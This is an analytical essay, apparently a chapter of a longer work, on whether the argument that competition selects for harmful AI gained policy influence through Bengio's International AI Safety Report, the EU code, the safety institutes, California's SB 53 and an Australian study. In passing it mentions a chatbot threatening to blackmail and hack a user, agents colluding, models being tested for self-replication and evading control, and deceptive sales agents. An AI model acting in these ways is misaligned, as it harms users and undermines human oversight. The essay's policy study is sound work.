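Official bodies can consult an argument's supporters, cite their papers or adopt policies that reflect their concerns before anyone has tested the argument in real markets. People close to the selection argument contributed to all three editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, and by February 2026 Yoshua Bengio's team was citing most of the main papers, though mostly for claims other than selection. But the main policies of 2025 concern individual models and companies.

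### Contributors close to the argument

The secretariat thanked Dan Hendrycks in 2024, and his co-author Mantas Mazeika was a writer on the first edition. Paul Christiano, whose essay on gradual failure the UK government had cited the year before, was a senior adviser to Bengio's interim report until he joined the US AI Safety Institute. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, advised on all three editions. In 2023 he and Andrew Critch wrote *TASRA*, which classifies large-scale risks from AI. One of its categories covers harm for which no single person or company is responsible, as in Critch's stories of multipolar failure.

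Mazeika was still a writer on Bengio's first full edition in January 2025, but its acknowledgements no longer mention Hendrycks. By 2026 Mazeika had left the writing group, but three of its 24 members had published on gradual catastrophe. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with four others, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh wrote the paper on accumulative risk. Bengio and colleagues also list about 70 informal reviewers, including Hendrycks, Lewis Hammond, Hammond's co-author Alan Chan, and Roel Dobbe, who had criticised the previous edition for separating technical problems from social ones.

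Sceptics had similar access. Sayash Kapoor was a writer again in 2026, and Arvind Narayanan advised on every edition. The team also cited Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI as Normal Technology* for the point that organisations may be slow to adopt AI.

These lists show who had a chance to influence the text, but not who did. Bengio had the final say, and his team used reviewers' comments only where they thought it appropriate. Hendrycks would be listed whatever he said and whether or not it was used. He might have asked for a paragraph on natural selection and not got it. He might equally have commented on something else, since the 2026 edition also cites his work on deception and on tests of dangerous knowledge.

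Comparing the editions doesn't settle whether individual writers influenced the text. The sentence about risk-taking among "surviving firms" appeared while Mazeika was a writer and disappeared after he left, but the report's scope and many of the other writers changed at the same time. Passive loss of control did not get a fuller account after Douglas and Duvenaud joined. The 2026 edition covers it mainly in a footnote and a few sentences on human autonomy, so any influence they had was not enough to make their thesis prominent.

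There is better evidence for Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's panel member, who said in January 2025 that the team had addressed Ireland's objections on human rights in later drafts. The IPCC allows this kind of check on a much larger scale by publishing reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. If Bengio's secretariat did the same, readers could see whether anyone had proposed a passage on selection and, if so, why the writers had rejected it.

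### What the team cited

A citation is more informative than a name in the acknowledgements because it supports a particular claim. The papers on gradual disempowerment and multi-agent risks came out too late for the interim report and the January 2025 edition, so only the 2026 edition could cite them. The two full editions use the main works for claims such as these:

| Work | Edition | What it supports |
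|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks on natural selection | 2025 | Researchers have only outlined how loss of control could lead to catastrophe |
| Hendrycks on natural selection | 2026 | Loss-of-control scenarios differ in severity and speed |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | 2026 | Some people may want to reduce human control; a chatbot threatened a user |
| Critch and Russell, *TASRA* | 2026 | Some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible |
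| Hammond and colleagues | 2026 | Groups of agents may miscoordinate, come into conflict or collude |
| Kulveit and colleagues | 2026 | People with weaker decision-making skills may be less able to oversee AI |
| Kasirzadeh | 2026 | Losses of individual autonomy may accumulate until they affect society |

The claim that competition spreads harmful traits is not among these. In 2026, Hendrycks's paper is one of six works cited for a sentence on how much the scenarios vary. A reader would learn that he describes a way of losing control, but not that he proposes a reason it might happen.

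Bengio's team treated *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly. In that paper, Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that people will build an "ecosystem of competing AIs" that may be hard to control in the long run. Bengio's team left out that prediction and used the paper for other things, including an example of one badly behaved system, a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them.

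Hammond and colleagues fared better. The 2026 edition reports their three ways for groups of agents to fail and cites them on errors that spread from one agent to another. But these citations are in the section on reliability, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which a system works as its developer or user intends. That definition suits miscoordination but suits collusion poorly, since two pricing agents that keep prices high may be doing what their owners want. It suits selection even less, because an agent that wins customers by cheating suppliers may be very reliable from its owner's point of view.

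Bengio's team changes the argument of Kulveit and colleagues more, citing them for the possibility that people will lose the skills they need to oversee AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that institutions will have less reason to serve people once AI does the work people used to do. Lost skills could make disempowerment harder to reverse, but the original argument would hold even if people kept their current skills. A government that accepted only the milder claim about skills might pay for training without changing institutions' incentives.

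The papers on AI races, which do model how selection acts among developers, received the same treatment as Hendrycks's. The citations therefore support the charge of dilution more than the claim of official standing. They also make it harder to defend the 2026 edition by saying that its writers did not know the relevant research.

Bengio and colleagues also do not cite Boudry and Friederich, who criticize the selection argument, in their discussion of loss of control. They cite four other works for the view that catastrophe is implausible. Carina Prunkl, a lead writer of the 2026 edition, co-wrote one of them, a philosophical study of arguments against existential risk.

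Citing contributors' work was common on all sides, and every work in the table has an author who wrote, advised on or reviewed the 2026 edition. This is normal in a scientific assessment, because the organisers recruit people who have published on the subject. But the same network of researchers accounts for both the citations and the contributor lists, so neither is independent evidence of wider recognition.

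The 2026 edition from Bengio's team also cites the January 2025 edition as the source for its sentence on the pressures behind decisions to deploy AI. The earlier edition explains those pressures only briefly and leaves out the selection mechanism. A claim can gain authority each time a new edition repeats it, even if nobody adds evidence.

Kulveit and colleagues, in turn, cite the 2024 interim report, alongside work by Critch. So researchers who worried about competition considered the series worth citing, as one would expect on the official-standing view. But citations by researchers do not show that a government used the reports.

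### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Developers can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. One chapter, for developers of the most capable models, names four systemic risks for them to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In the code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

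That definition covers a single model. An appendix comes closer to multi-agent risk. Under it, developers should consider whether a model tends to collude, miscoordinate or come into conflict with other AI systems. But each developer examines its own model, and the code makes no one responsible for finding out whether models with these tendencies are gaining customers or being imitated.

Rules about single models can still weaken selection if they apply to every competitor. Meta refused to sign the code, but it must meet the AI Act's duties anyway if it offers such models in the EU. If regulators enforce those duties evenly, a developer gains less by skipping safety tests. This mostly affects developers, however. Lenders could still compete by dropping human checks on a model that meets every requirement.

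Bengio's reports may not be the reason the code includes loss of control, because people who worked on them also helped draft the code. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted it, and Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser on all three editions of the reports, chaired another. Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the 2024 and 2025 editions, was a vice-chair. They could have raised the same concerns during the drafting if the reports had never existed.

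The AI Act is another likely source. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal articles, already mention problems in controlling AI and aligning it with human intentions. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, five months before the interim report. The reports may have helped the drafters explain or defend the entry on loss of control, but they were probably not the reason for it.

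### The safety institutes

On 22 May 2024, five days after the interim report came out, the UK government announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety". Its AI Safety Institute would run the programme, which was meant to help society adapt to AI and to protect the systems society depends on. This kind of research is closer to studying whole populations of AI systems than testing a single model is.

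The timing seems to suggest a link, but five days is too short to design a grant programme. Drafts of the interim report might have influenced officials, since the institute hosted the report's secretariat, or the institute's own plans might have influenced the secretariat. Records of when officials first proposed the grants would help distinguish these possibilities.

Much of the government testing that Bengio and colleagues cite in 2026 concerns single systems. The UK institute's RepliBench, for example, measures whether a model can do the tasks needed to copy itself onto other computers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but had more mixed results on others. In the United States, NIST worked on tests of whether attackers can hijack an agent.

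RepliBench is relevant to selection, but it tests only whether a model can copy itself, not which copies would spread or whether the successful ones would do more harm.

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, about two weeks after the publication of the January 2025 edition, whose foreword he had signed. The institute would now concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The report had a section on bias, so signing the foreword did not commit Kyle to working on every subject it covered.

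In June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He wanted it to examine demonstrable risks, including those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This shift owed more to the change of administration in Washington than to anything Bengio's team wrote. Both governments directed their institutes towards dangers that they can look for in one model at a time.

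This emphasis may have practical causes. A government can ask a company for access to a model and test whether it helps with a cyberattack. Officials would need several years of data from many companies to study selection, and the companies would regard much of that data as secret. Governments might therefore neglect selection even if they found the argument convincing.

### California's law

In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers of advanced AI to publish their safety frameworks. The law's findings refer to a working group that Newsom had set up to advise on AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group wrote, draws on the January 2025 edition of Bengio's report and its three categories of risk. Bengio's report may therefore have influenced the law indirectly.

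Rishi Bommasani, the California paper's first listed author, was in the writing group for every edition of Bengio's report. His co-author Scott Singer joined the group for the 2026 edition, which cites the California paper as one source on the history of concerns about loss of control. As with the EU code, shared authors make it hard to tell how much Bengio's report itself contributed.

The concerns that reached the law were mostly about severe accidents and misuse. Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving an advanced model. Covered incidents include a model evading the control of its developer or user.

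This definition would miss most of the harm expected under the selection argument. Suppose 1,000 companies each adopt a slightly less honest sales agent because honest ones lose customers, and each agent causes $2 million in losses. The total is $2 billion, twice the law's threshold, but no single incident comes near that threshold. The law could still help indirectly. If the largest developers must all publish their frameworks, customers and rivals can see who has weakened theirs, which may make it harder to cut corners unnoticed.

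### Australia

Australia's industry department commissioned the government document that most closely matches the selection argument, the Gradient Institute's 2026 study. The study describes how competition between agents can select for harmful strategies. It also cites Bengio's 2026 edition, so it might appear to connect the series to official concern about selection.

But it uses that edition for points about agents that fail, not about selection. The Gradient Institute had also been working on groups of agents before the edition appeared. Bengio and colleagues cite the institute's 2025 study on the danger that agents built on the same model will fail together. The institute reviewed both full editions, so ideas could have travelled in either direction.

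The Australian government gave some official standing to concerns about selection by commissioning and publishing the 2026 study, which is separate from the series that Bengio chairs.

### What would show that the reports changed policy

Bengio's team could not recommend policies, so researchers have no list of proposals to compare with later laws, which makes the reports' effect hard to measure. A government that took the reports seriously could still respond in many ways, including by waiting for more evidence before acting.

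A law's resemblance to the report is weak evidence that the report influenced it. Companies had already moved in a similar direction, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Legislators could have copied those frameworks without reading any edition of the report. They also heard from company lobbyists and campaigners, and reacted to new models and to elections.

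Policy drafts would provide better evidence. If officials added a provision after an edition came out, cited the relevant passage and explained that it had changed their minds, that would be strong evidence that the report had an effect. Interviews could also help, although officials may be more willing to credit a respected scientific report than a lobbyist. Researchers could also compare governments that received early drafts of the report with similar ones that did not, but governments that nominate advisers probably already care more about AI safety.

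The selection argument's effect on policy would be easier to see if a regulator tracked whether companies with weaker oversight were gaining market share, and tightened its rules when they were. The regulator would have little reason to collect those figures unless it thought that careless companies might displace careful ones. A rule that every developer must test its models would be weaker evidence, because it could come from concern about accidents, misuse or racing.
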